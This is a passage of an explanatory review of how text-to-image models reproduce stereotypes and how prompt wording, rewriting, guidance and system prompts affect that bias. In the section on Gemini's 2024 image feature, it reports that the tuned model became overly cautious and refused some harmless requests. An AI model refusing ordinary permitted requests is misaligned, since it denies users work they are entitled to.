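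The pictures also did not become more balanced overall. The 25 combinations were on average 37 percentage points away from an even split between men and women, both with the neutral prompts and with the added instructions. Some combinations, such as FLUX's software engineers, became much more balanced, but others went from one extreme to the other or moved away from a fairly even split.

Race followed a similar pattern. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. Imagen 4 drew only white CEOs at first and no white CEOs afterward. DALL·E 3's CEOs became more mixed, going from 80 percent Asian to 40 percent Asian, 40 percent white and 20 percent Black, but the racial mix of its athletes didn't change.

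The instruction's wording may partly explain the overshoot. It specifies diversity "across the batch", but the sample code that Raza and colleagues published requests one picture at a time. A model that generates each picture separately can't balance the ten pictures. If the instruction makes a woman the most likely result for one picture, a woman will also be the most likely result for the other nine. A picture of one person also can't be diverse in gender.

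Raza and colleagues generated only ten pictures per combination and didn't run significance tests. If three of ten pictures show women, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. They also ran the two open models, FLUX and SDXL Turbo, with fixed seeds, which may have made the pictures in a batch more alike. The large changes, such as from 0 to 100 percent, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small ones could easily be.

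We also can't tell what "avoid stereotypes" contributed, because every longer prompt included the diversity request too. Separating their effects would take two more sets of pictures, one with each instruction alone. I suspect the diversity request accounted for most of the effect, since it at least names gender and ethnicity as the things to vary.

### Gender-neutral wording

Another approach is to remove anything in the prompt that hints at gender. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested this in nine languages on five models, with 100 pictures for each of 3,630 prompts. Many languages force the user to pick a gender. For example, a German speaker who wants a picture of a doctor usually types "Doktor", which is grammatically masculine but by convention covers everyone.

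For 150 occupations, the researchers compared the job title with a description that avoids it. For example, "accountant" became "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". They measured bias as the average distance between one gender's share of the pictures and one half. The score is 0 if every prompt produces an even split and 0.5 if every prompt produces only one gender. With 100 pictures per prompt, a model that picked each gender at random with equal probability would still score about 0.04.

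Gender-neutral descriptions often reduced the bias, and the average reduction was substantial. The largest improvements were in French and in the AltDiffusion model. But every model still had a clear gender bias in every language. The abstract calls these strategies "largely ineffective", which seems too harsh given the average reduction.

German also has a gender-neutral spelling that joins the masculine and feminine forms with a star, as in "Jurist*in" for a lawyer. This spelling gave slightly lower bias than either the ordinary title or the description, but it tended to turn men into women and rarely the reverse. This is probably because the text encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The star seems to have little effect, so the model receives something close to the word for a female lawyer. The spelling could make the imbalance worse for jobs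 that the models already draw as female.

Because the descriptions describe an activity, the models produced more scenes and fewer portraits, so they needed somewhat more attempts to produce 100 visible faces. For MultiFusion, one of the older models, the median rose from 109 attempts to 122.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried explicitly feminine job titles, and the models then drew almost only women in every language that has such titles. These titles worked far better than the anti-stereotype requests in IMPLICIT-Bench, but the images were portraits in which only gender had to be correct.

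### Rewriting the prompt after seeing the picture

The largest reported improvements come from a system that looks at the first pictures before changing the prompt. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested it on DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, with 100 short prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives such as "beautiful". It works in four steps:

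1. The image model draws four pictures for the original prompt.
2. GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, answers a list of 9 to 12 questions about whether they reinforce negative stereotypes of, for example, gender, clothing or background.
3. GPT-4o writes a longer prompt that keeps the original request and adds details to counter the stereotypes it found.
4. The image model draws four new pictures, and GPT-4o answers the same questions again.

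The Social Stereotype Index, the share of questions answered "yes", fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities (61 percent), from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations (69 percent) and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives (51 percent). All three image models improved in all three categories.

These rewritten prompts counter specific stereotypes rather than giving a general instruction. The prompt "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" had produced rural and market scenes. GPT-4o had access to those images, which allowed it to rewrite the prompt to request a "confident Bangladeshi person standing in an urban environment, dressed smartly". When Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts without specifying the stereotype, the images didn't improve.

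GPT-4o found the stereotypes, wrote the prompts against them and graded the results with the same questions. This is a serious problem because a prompt that removes exactly what GPT-4o detects will score well even if the stereotype persists in a form it doesn't detect.

Barve and colleagues had two members of their own team check GPT-4o's answers for 90 sets of pictures, and the average agreement was 88 percent. This offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because GPT-4o answered "yes" to only about 14 percent of the questions about the new pictures. Two judges who each said "yes" at random that often would still agree about 76 percent of the time. Errors could explain the whole drop only if they made the original pictures look worse and the new ones look better, which seems unlikely. The reduction is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

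The main person in the picture often stayed the same. A musician was still a Black man with a guitar, but at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. Dietitians were still all women, and furious people were still all men. The prompts mostly changed the setting, the clothes and the number of people. For example, a request for a CEO produced a diverse group around a conference table.

This can also lower the index by making the picture less relevant to the prompt. The index for "a photo of a felon" fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer clearly showed a felon. The pictures of Bangladeshi people lost some of their local character along with the stereotype. Unlike the IMPLICIT-Bench score, the index does not penalize lost relevance.

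Across 153 comparisons, the 17 participants preferred the new pictures 47 percent of the time and the original ones 43 percent, and were undecided in the rest. Some said they valued diversity but still found the stereotypical picture closer to what they had imagined.

### Pictures of disability

Most of this research is about gender and race, with much less evidence on disability. Two studies from 2026 address "mitigation" for disability images, but neither tested an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

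*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared DALL·E 3, whose developer has added safeguards to diversify the people in its pictures, with SDXL, which has few safeguards. The researchers requested pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. An automatic analysis rated the overall mood as negative in 99 percent of SDXL's pictures and 88 percent of DALL·E 3's. But human raters shown one picture from each model chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgments.

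DALL·E 3 tended to draw isolated figures in dark rooms, and the automatic analysis seems to have missed these cues when the face looked neutral. Tian and colleagues suggest that safeguards meant to diversify pictures may add details that exaggerate a stereotype. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show that the safeguards were responsible. The study also used only three raters, and only one of them showed a clear preference individually.

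Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, tested whether more detail in the prompt helps. They generated 119,680 pictures with 17 models, including Qwen-Image and smaller models from OpenAI and Google. The pictures for the prompt "Photo of a disabled person" mostly showed wheelchairs, and the person was often elderly. The researchers then added to the prompt a gender, age or race, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading.

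These additions brought only limited improvements. Adding activities most improved how competent disabled people looked, according to an automatic score that compares each picture with words such as "confident" and "lazy". But the pictures remained less varied than those of people without a stated disability. This may be partly because a still picture needs some visible sign of disability, and a wheelchair is the easiest one to recognize. An instruction to avoid stereotypes wouldn't specify what to show instead of a wheelchair.

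### Which wordings work?

Prompts work most reliably when they name what should appear, especially a person's gender. Explicitly feminine job titles worked almost every time in portraits. Specific descriptions of setting and clothing also work well, at least according to GPT-4o's scoring.

Requests for diversity strongly affect the gender and race of the people depicted, but the direction is hard to predict. The outputs of Imagen 4, SDXL Turbo and Grok-2 Image all changed a lot and often overshot, while those of FLUX and DALL·E 3 improved for some jobs and got worse or stayed the same for others. Gender-neutral wording is safer but has a weaker effect. Forbidding a named object, such as a puzzle piece, has the least evidence behind it, and that evidence isn't encouraging.

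None of these studies tested "avoid stereotypes" on its own, and none tested any avoidance instruction on GPT Image 2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but that wouldn't settle how many of ten software engineers should be women. A user who wants five women can write five prompts for a woman and five for a man.

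## Why does a stereotype survive an instruction against it inside the generator?

A stereotype can survive an instruction because the instruction is only one influence on the picture. In the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation", the word "woman" competes with what the model associates with "mover", and a later step called guidance can amplify whichever influence is stronger. Researchers have measured several parts of this process, mostly in older models. None of the studies below traced this prompt from text to image, so the explanation of why Qwen-Image draws a man is partly inference.

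### From words to vectors

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Qwen-Image uses a language model for this, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, a smaller network trained to match pictures with captions. Both encoders process the prompt from left to right, so the vector for "mover" can include information from "woman", which comes before it, but not the reverse.

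These vectors carry associations as well as meanings. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) compared CLIP's vectors for single words with average vectors for men and women, built from 1,000 generated pictures. "Pink" was close to the average for women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the average for men. The associations also appear in the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender bias score (where 0 is an even split) for pictures of an assistant rose from below 0.6 to over 0.9 when the assistant wore a scarf. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that suits and bow ties were associated with masculine prompts and ponytails with feminine ones.

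A correlation between vectors doesn't prove that the vectors cause the bias. Li and colleagues therefore changed them, removing the part of a word's vector that points toward "woman":

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

Here c is the word's vector, s is the vector for "woman", and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. They tried this on "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", which normally produces a woman. Removing the "woman" part from either of the whole phrases "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man. Removing it from a single word, such as "pink", changed little, probably because neighboring words carry some of the same information. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it, because the vector for "woman" also contains the idea of a person.

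That demonstration rests on a few pictures, but Dai and colleagues' steering experiment supports it on a larger scale and with a newer encoder. Steering with only the two attributes ("man" and "woman", for the mover) cut Qwen-Image's average stereotype rating from 3.39 to 2.18 out of 5. The denoising network stayed the same, so the vectors do affect the stereotype. This doesn't show that the whole stereotype is in the encoder, because the denoiser has also learned to link movers with men.

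Even words with no obvious connection to gender can change the proportion of men and women in the images. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, found that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. "Helping with relocation" may have a similar effect on the mover, though nobody seems to have tested it separately.

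### From vectors to regions of the picture

The denoising network uses attention to decide which words affect which part of the picture. Each small patch of the unfinished picture has a query vector q, and each word has a key vector k. The weight of word j for that patch is

exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the words. Suppose the patch where the mover's face will appear scores 1 for "woman" and 2 for "mover", and ignore the other words. The weights are then 27 and 73 percent, so the face takes most of its information from "mover". If that word's vector leans toward men, the face may become a man's even though the prompt names a woman. These scores are invented, and the real network repeats the calculation many times in many layers.

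The order of the steps matters too. The unfinished picture at step t is a mixture,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ runs from almost 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. When ᾱₜ is close to 0, noise drowns out details such as eyelashes, and only broad features such as a large figure beside a van can take shape. Later steps fill in the details around those broad features. If the early steps have settled on a tall, broad-shouldered figure, later ones are more likely to add a beard than to start again.

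This account follows from the mathematics, but the evidence on when gender is determined is less direct. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which male and female pictures followed different paths during denoising. Plitsis and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict gender from activity in the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser. They then searched for neutral-sounding prompts that the classifiers associated with men. These prompts raised the share of men in the finished pictures to 91 percent, from 69 percent with ordinary prompts. The denoiser's activity therefore contains usable information about gender, but the experiment doesn't show after which step it is too late for a word like "woman" to change the gender in the picture.

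### Guidance

A network that simply followed its training would often produce pictures that only loosely match the prompt. Most generators therefore use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + w [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

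- xₜ is the unfinished picture and t is the current step.
- c is the encoded prompt and ∅ is an encoded empty prompt.
- ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, and ε̃ is the combined estimate that the program uses.
- w is the guidance scale. At 1, guidance has no effect, and higher values exaggerate the prompt.

Dai and colleagues used a scale of 4 for Qwen-Image and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3. (Some papers, including the one by Plitsis and colleagues, write the formula so that a scale of 3 means the same as 4 here.)

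The bracket contains every change the prompt makes, whether or not the user wanted it. Suppose one direction in the noise estimate corresponds to a masculine appearance, with a value of 0.1 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for the mover prompt. At a guidance scale of 4, the result is 0.1 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.9. Guidance multiplies this side effect by the same factor as the changes that produce the boxes and the van.

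In an idealized model, guidance makes each picture's probability proportional to p(x) p(c|x)ʷ, where p(x) is its probability without a prompt and p(c|x) measures how well the prompt fits it. The table applies this to movers, assuming that half the people are women when there is no prompt and that how well the prompt fits a picture depends only on whether it shows a woman or a man.

| Guidance scale | Women for "a mover" | Women for "a woman mover", if the model mostly follows the word | Women for "a woman mover", if "mover" slightly outweighs it |
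|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 84% | 31% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 94% | 20% |

Guidance helps the request in the third column and hurts it in the fourth, although the two start only 15 points apart. This could explain why some anti-stereotype prompts fail repeatedly across seeds while others nearly always work. Lowering the scale therefore isn't a general remedy, since it would weaken the requests that already succeed.

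Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect in real models, including the recent FLUX.2. The majority group's share of the pictures rose with the guidance scale. They reduced this effect by shifting the empty prompt's vector along the line between "male" and "female". The shift changes only the guidance step, so this is good evidence that guidance itself causes part of the bias. But their experiments concern the model's defaults, so the last two columns of the table remain an inference.

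### Attributes that disappear or end up on someone else

A model has to connect each attribute in the prompt with the right person, which researchers call attribute binding. When binding fails, the attribute may disappear, as "woman" does in the mover pictures, or attach to someone or something else.

*How Bias Binds* offers less evidence on this than its title suggests, because it mainly measures how clothes and objects change a person's apparent gender. Its clearest example of a binding error is a single picture from a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompt asked for an assistant in an orange hat, and the model produced a woman with a dark hat and orange clothes.

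Binding should be harder with two people, because the image patches for each person have to give more weight to the words describing that person than to the words describing the other. This may have contributed to Midjourney's failure to draw Black doctors treating white children.

The training data may make binding hard to learn. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Only 17 percent of the pictures with people showed both men and women, and captions described the picture as a whole. Such data gives a model relatively few examples that require matching one word to the woman and another to the man beside her. Girrbach and colleagues didn't test whether this causes binding errors.

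### When "not" works like a mention

CLIP is very bad at negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that it often gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. They also tested whether CLIP could choose the correct description of a picture from four options. On one set of pictures, it was right 82 percent of the time when the correct description stated what was present, but only 3 percent when it stated what was absent. Random guessing would score 25 percent. CLIP scored below chance because it tended to match nouns and ignore "not", so it could rate "this image does not include a dog" as a good match for a picture of a dog. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

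These were tests of encoders, and a generator might have compensated for the problem. Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that generators mostly don't.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave six generators pairs of prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Human raters who looked at the "without" pictures from FLUX.2 and a later version of Qwen-Image still saw the excluded item in 87 percent of cases. They often disagreed about how clearly it was present, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the failure is plainly common.

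Software also scored how strongly each forbidden thing appeared. Subtracting the negated prompt's score from the positive prompt's gives a suppression score, where 1 is perfect suppression and 0 is no effect. The open models' suppression scores were below 0.04, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09. The software misses some successes that people notice, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the scores themselves.

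In all three open models, prompts that expressed a negation with an opposite, such as "dirty" for something that isn't clean, worked better than prompts that used "no" or "not". Qwen-Image scored 0.051 with opposites and 0.011 with "no" or "not". "A woman mover" should therefore work better than "a mover who is not a man", though the benchmark contained no stereotypes.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared how eleven versions of image models handled requests such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Both pictures had to contain a cup, so a model couldn't succeed by leaving it out. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for five of the models.

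| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two positive statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 |

All nine newer models beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on positive statements, but only four beat it on negated ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails to draw a red cup when the prompt asks for one, so it also draws fewer red cups when the prompt says "non-red". It probably doesn't handle the negation any better than the newer models do. A model that draws requested objects more reliably but misses the negation will draw what the prompt forbids. Elfatairy and colleagues found this error in 41.5 percent of failed statements, more than any other kind.

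This could explain the puzzle pieces in DALL·E 3's pictures of autism. "Avoid stereotypes" differs because it names no object. The encoder has to represent the general idea of a stereotype, and the denoiser has to connect that idea with the gender of a mover. Very few web captions would teach it that connection.

### Negative prompts

Many open generators have a second text box for things the user doesn't want. A negative prompt in this box works differently from the word "not". The program puts it into the guidance formula in place of the empty prompt:

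ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, n) + w [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, n)]

where n is the encoded negative prompt. The encoder processes "man" as an ordinary mention of a man, and the subtraction then pushes the picture away from it. The model doesn't have to understand negation at all.

In the earlier example, the mover prompt had a value of 0.3 for masculine appearance. If the negative prompt "man" has a value of 0.6, the result at a scale of 4 is 0.6 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.6, compared with 0.9 for the empty prompt. Typing "no men" into the negative box is logically a request for men, but it would probably produce fewer of them, because the encoder represents "no men" much like "men".

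The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this reasoning. When they shifted the empty prompt's vector toward one gender, guidance pushed the pictures toward the other. They edited the vector directly, though, rather than typing a negative prompt. None of these studies measured how well a negative prompt such as "man" corrects a stereotype.

A negative prompt of "man" also pushes the image away from everything else the model associates with the word, which may include muscles, overalls and heavy boxes. Negative prompts work only where a program makes both noise estimates and lets the user change the second. Some fast models make only one estimate, and many commercial services have no field for a negative prompt.

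### Few examples in the training data

Models also learn stereotypes from the pictures that are most common in their training data. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often 3,710 words for people, mostly occupations and social roles, appeared in captions of pictures of men and of women. They then prompted two early versions of Stable Diffusion with each word up to 500 times. For the main list of words, a straight-line fit to the caption counts explained about 64 percent of the variation in the gender of the generated people. This is a correlation, and the captions came from a collection related to the models' training data, not the training data itself, but it is strong evidence that the models' defaults largely follow the data.

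Models can also appear to exaggerate the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion's pictures and its training data. They measured amplification as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. If women are 25 percent of the engineers in training and 10 percent in the output, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average was 12.6 points.

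Most of this amplification came from how people write captions. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They did so for 68 percent of female mechanics and 30 percent of male ones. Suppose the data contain 20 female and 80 male mechanics. About 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't mention gender, so women make up only about 10 percent of the pictures from which the model learns the word "mechanic" without a gender attached. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the output only with training examples whose captions didn't mention gender and closely resembled their prompts, amplification fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7 points.

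The same captioning habit should make explicit requests easier, because many of the rare pictures of female mechanics have captions that identify them as women. When prompted with training captions that mentioned gender, Stable Diffusion drew the right gender 98 percent of the time. The scarcity of such pictures therefore can't fully explain failed requests, at least for the gender of one person in a familiar occupation. The 98 percent figure is a best case, because the model had already trained on those captions.

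"A woman mover" may be much rarer than "female mechanic" in Qwen-Image's training data, and "mover" has other meanings. Alibaba, which made the model, hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't count the examples. A useful test would take a model trained on a public dataset and compare its success rates for many pairs of gender and occupation with how often each pair appears in that dataset.

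### What a language-model encoder changes

Newer models are much better at drawing what a prompt names. Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfied both of two positive statements in 7 percent of its pictures, compared with 38 percent for Qwen-Image and 50 percent for FLUX.2-dev. Dropped and misplaced attributes have therefore probably become less common. Qwen-Image also follows anti-stereotype requests more often than Stable Diffusion 3 does, but still only about half the time.

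It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the encoder, because newer models also have larger denoisers and better captions. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP that had extra training on negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent, and the two versions also used different guidance scales. A better representation of "not red" seems to help little if the denoiser hasn't learned to use it.

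Qwen-Image's results show that negation remains a problem even when the encoder is a language model. Language models that process images also struggle with negation in ordinary question answering. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance falls and then rises as the models get larger. The largest encoders might therefore handle "not" well, but the denoiser would still have to learn from examples to leave things out.

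A language-model encoder doesn't remove the other two causes either. Guidance still magnifies the majority group in FLUX.2, and interpreting prompts better can't make up for pictures missing from the training data. Measuring the encoder's contribution would require training the same denoiser on the same pictures twice, once with CLIP and once with a language model, and then prompting both versions for a woman mover.

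## What happens when the instruction is withdrawn, or kept on permanently?

When a user drops the counter-stereotype from a prompt, an image model goes straight back to its stereotyped default. A company can prevent this by adding its own instruction to every request, but the instruction then also applies to requests it doesn't suit, and somebody has to decide what mix of people the pictures should show.

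### Why one prompt leaves no trace

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* describes image generation in newer systems with two formulas:

e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

- u is the user's prompt, and s is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company adds.
- f is the text encoder, which turns the two texts into the vectors e.
- ε is the random noise, and g is the network that turns the noise and the vectors into the picture x.

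Earlier requests don't appear in either formula. Suppose 10 percent of a model's pictures for "a mover" show a woman. Someone asks for "a woman mover" a thousand times and then goes back to "a mover". The encoder, system prompt and image network haven't changed, so the chance of getting a woman is still 10 percent. If the program reused an old seed with a deterministic sampling method, it would produce the same picture as before.

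One in ten of these users will still get a woman and may conclude that the model has learned from the instruction. Only a comparison of many pictures generated from neutral prompts before and after the instruction was used would show that it hasn't.

In people, the effect of a counterstereotype can outlast the exposure and then fade. The effect of the rescue story on IAT scores, for example, almost vanished within a few days. Psychologists can ask how fast such an effect declines, whether a reminder would revive it, and whether suppressing a stereotype makes it stronger later. An instruction to an image model has no effect on later, separate requests, so waiting makes no difference and no rebound can occur. Repeating the instruction doesn't change the model either, whereas students who met female professors week after week may well have changed.

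The closest human parallel is the request that participants keep the rescue story in mind during the first test. That request no longer applied by the second session.

### Chats, saved memory and edited pictures

The reset happens only if the new request is sent without the earlier conversation, which chat systems often include. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, talked with the user and wrote the prompts for the image model. If the user had just asked for a woman mover, GPT-4 could also write "woman" into the next prompt.

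OpenAI later moved image generation into the language model GPT‑4o, which can also take pictures as input (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). OpenAI illustrated the new generator with a picture of a whiteboard that lists "native in-context learning" among the advantages of such a design. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from earlier material in the conversation, with no change to the model's weights.

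Saved memory can extend this to new conversations. If an assistant stores a note that a user likes to see women in manual jobs, it can use the note months later. Editing should preserve even more, because the earlier picture is part of the input. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says users can change a picture's setting or style while keeping more of its details than before. If a user asks to add rain to a picture of a woman mover, the edited picture should therefore still show a woman.

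In all these cases, software puts old material back into the input. The effect lasts only while the material stays there, and it doesn't affect what the next person who asks for a mover gets.

Neither these documents nor the studies discussed below measure how much of a counter-stereotype carries over from one turn to the next. A tester could open many chats with a request for a woman mover, ask for "another mover" in half of them and "an electrician" in the other half, and compare the results with those from fresh chats. This would show whether the effect persists for movers and whether it transfers to another occupation.

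### Instructions that companies keep in force

In July 2022, OpenAI announced the first well-known permanent correction, a technique that took effect whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. It also doesn't explain how the technique worked.

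The method for DALL·E 3 is better documented. In an early trial, the people in its pictures tended to be white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the instructions that ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts, so that a request for a portrait of a veterinarian would lead to more varied descriptions.

OpenAI then scored several versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts followed its own guidelines. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the tuned one 64.0. When a second language model rewrote the prompts again, the score rose to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because a second rewrite takes time, so users got about a fifth of the best version's improvement. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and they rate the prompts, so they don't measure how much the pictures improved.

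Rewriting also had side effects. OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Specifying one person's race could also change how another person in the image looked. One prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the man was Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian, but when he was African, her appearance didn't change to match his.

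Users usually didn't see the rewritten text, which could be much longer than their prompts. When Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* tested DALL·E 3 in spring 2024, the system expanded "generate a banana" into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. Brookings points out that the same step could turn "a group of pedestrians" into "a diverse group of pedestrians".

### Gemini's historical pictures

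In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" because of misleading pictures of historical figures. The pictures included indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026, *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*).

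The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to exclude prompts that clearly shouldn't show a range. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

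Raghavan doesn't say whether Google did this tuning with added text, further training or both, so the failure shows a risk of permanent corrections in general but isn't clear evidence about prompt rewriting.

A rule like the one OpenAI announced in 2022 can easily add diversity where it doesn't fit the context. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies neither race nor gender, so a rule that applies whenever those words are missing would diversify the soldier just as it diversifies a firefighter. To avoid this, the system has to take into account what the rest of the prompt implies. The company has to anticipate every request, whereas a user who adds "a woman" to a single prompt can judge whether it fits.

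A rule can do milder damage in other cases. Barve and colleagues argue that many stereotypical cues are harmless and make a picture clearer or more culturally relevant, so removing them all would lose information the user wanted.

### System prompts as a cause and a remedy

A company's standing instruction can introduce bias even when the instruction has nothing to do with fairness. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested eight models with 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The four models that use a language model to interpret prompts had more skewed results on average than the four that don't, and Qwen-Image's results were the most skewed. The two groups also differ in training data and design, so this comparison alone can't show that the language model caused the difference.

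The researchers therefore removed the system prompts, which ask for things like color, quantity and spatial relations. This weakened the associations between occupations and gender in the text encoder, but changed the pictures much less. The study's bias score runs from 0, where every category appears equally often, to 1, where only one appears. Without its system prompt, Qwen-Image's score for neutral occupations fell from 0.859 to 0.845. The system prompt accounts for only a small part of the bias in the model's pictures.

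Replacing the system prompt had a larger effect. In FairPro, the language model inside the generator reads the user's prompt, identifies stereotypes the picture might contain, and writes a new system prompt for that request. The method is supposed to keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. The table compares it with simpler approaches.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
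| The usual one | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| General fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| General instruction, written after thinking about possible biases | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| New instruction for each prompt (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The general fairness instruction, which is the simplest for a company to leave switched on, made both models slightly more biased. The differences are small and the researchers give no margin of error, so the instruction may have had no effect, but it didn't reduce bias. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that rewriting prompts worked only when the rewrite targeted a known stereotype.

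FairPro needs no list of stereotypes because the language model infers them from the prompt. It adds little time (5 percent for Qwen-Image), and the pictures matched complex prompts about as well as before. But bias scores remained high. In Qwen-Image, the average gender bias score across all prompts fell from 0.925 to 0.816, and the age score barely moved. The measure somewhat exaggerates the remaining bias because it has three gender categories and seven ethnic ones, so an even split between men and women wouldn't score 0. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't remove the bias in the model itself.

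The study also shows two ways prompt rewriting can go wrong. When a language model expanded neutral job titles into longer descriptions, it often added words such as "his" or "late 40s". Pictures also became less varied in other respects when the prompt specified one attribute. The prompt "A female civil engineer", for example, often produced white women with blonde hair. A company that corrects a gender imbalance by adding "female" to prompts might therefore make the pictures less racially diverse.

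### Counting what the model has already drawn

A standing instruction can't balance a series of pictures if the system treats each one separately. Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DebiasPI*, solved this by keeping a count. They wanted to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success, such as "From Homeless to Harvard", with DALL·E 3. Their program works as follows:

1. The user sets a target, such as 25 women and 25 men.
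2. The program sends the headline and the remaining numbers to the model, which picks an attribute and draws the picture.
3. The program finds out what the picture shows, either by asking the model or by using separate image-recognition software, and subtracts one from that category.
4. When a category reaches zero, the program tells the model to stop drawing it.

Without intervention, 98.5 percent of the people in the images were men. Listing "male" and "female" as options in the prompt reduced the share of men to 71 percent, and asking for half of each reduced it to 56 percent. The researchers report a perfect balance when the prompt gave the count. They also asked for 90 percent women in a set of 50 and got 45 women and 5 men.

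The count worked less well for other attributes. A request for 90 percent white people produced 80 percent (40 out of 50), and the model couldn't draw the four palest skin tones even when the target was weighted heavily toward light skin.

Listing the options also brought out another stereotype. In 93 of 200 pictures, DALL·E 3 drew two panels, one before the person's success and one after. In 14 of these, the person's skin tone changed between the panels, always becoming lighter. The researchers had to tell the model to draw one person in one picture.

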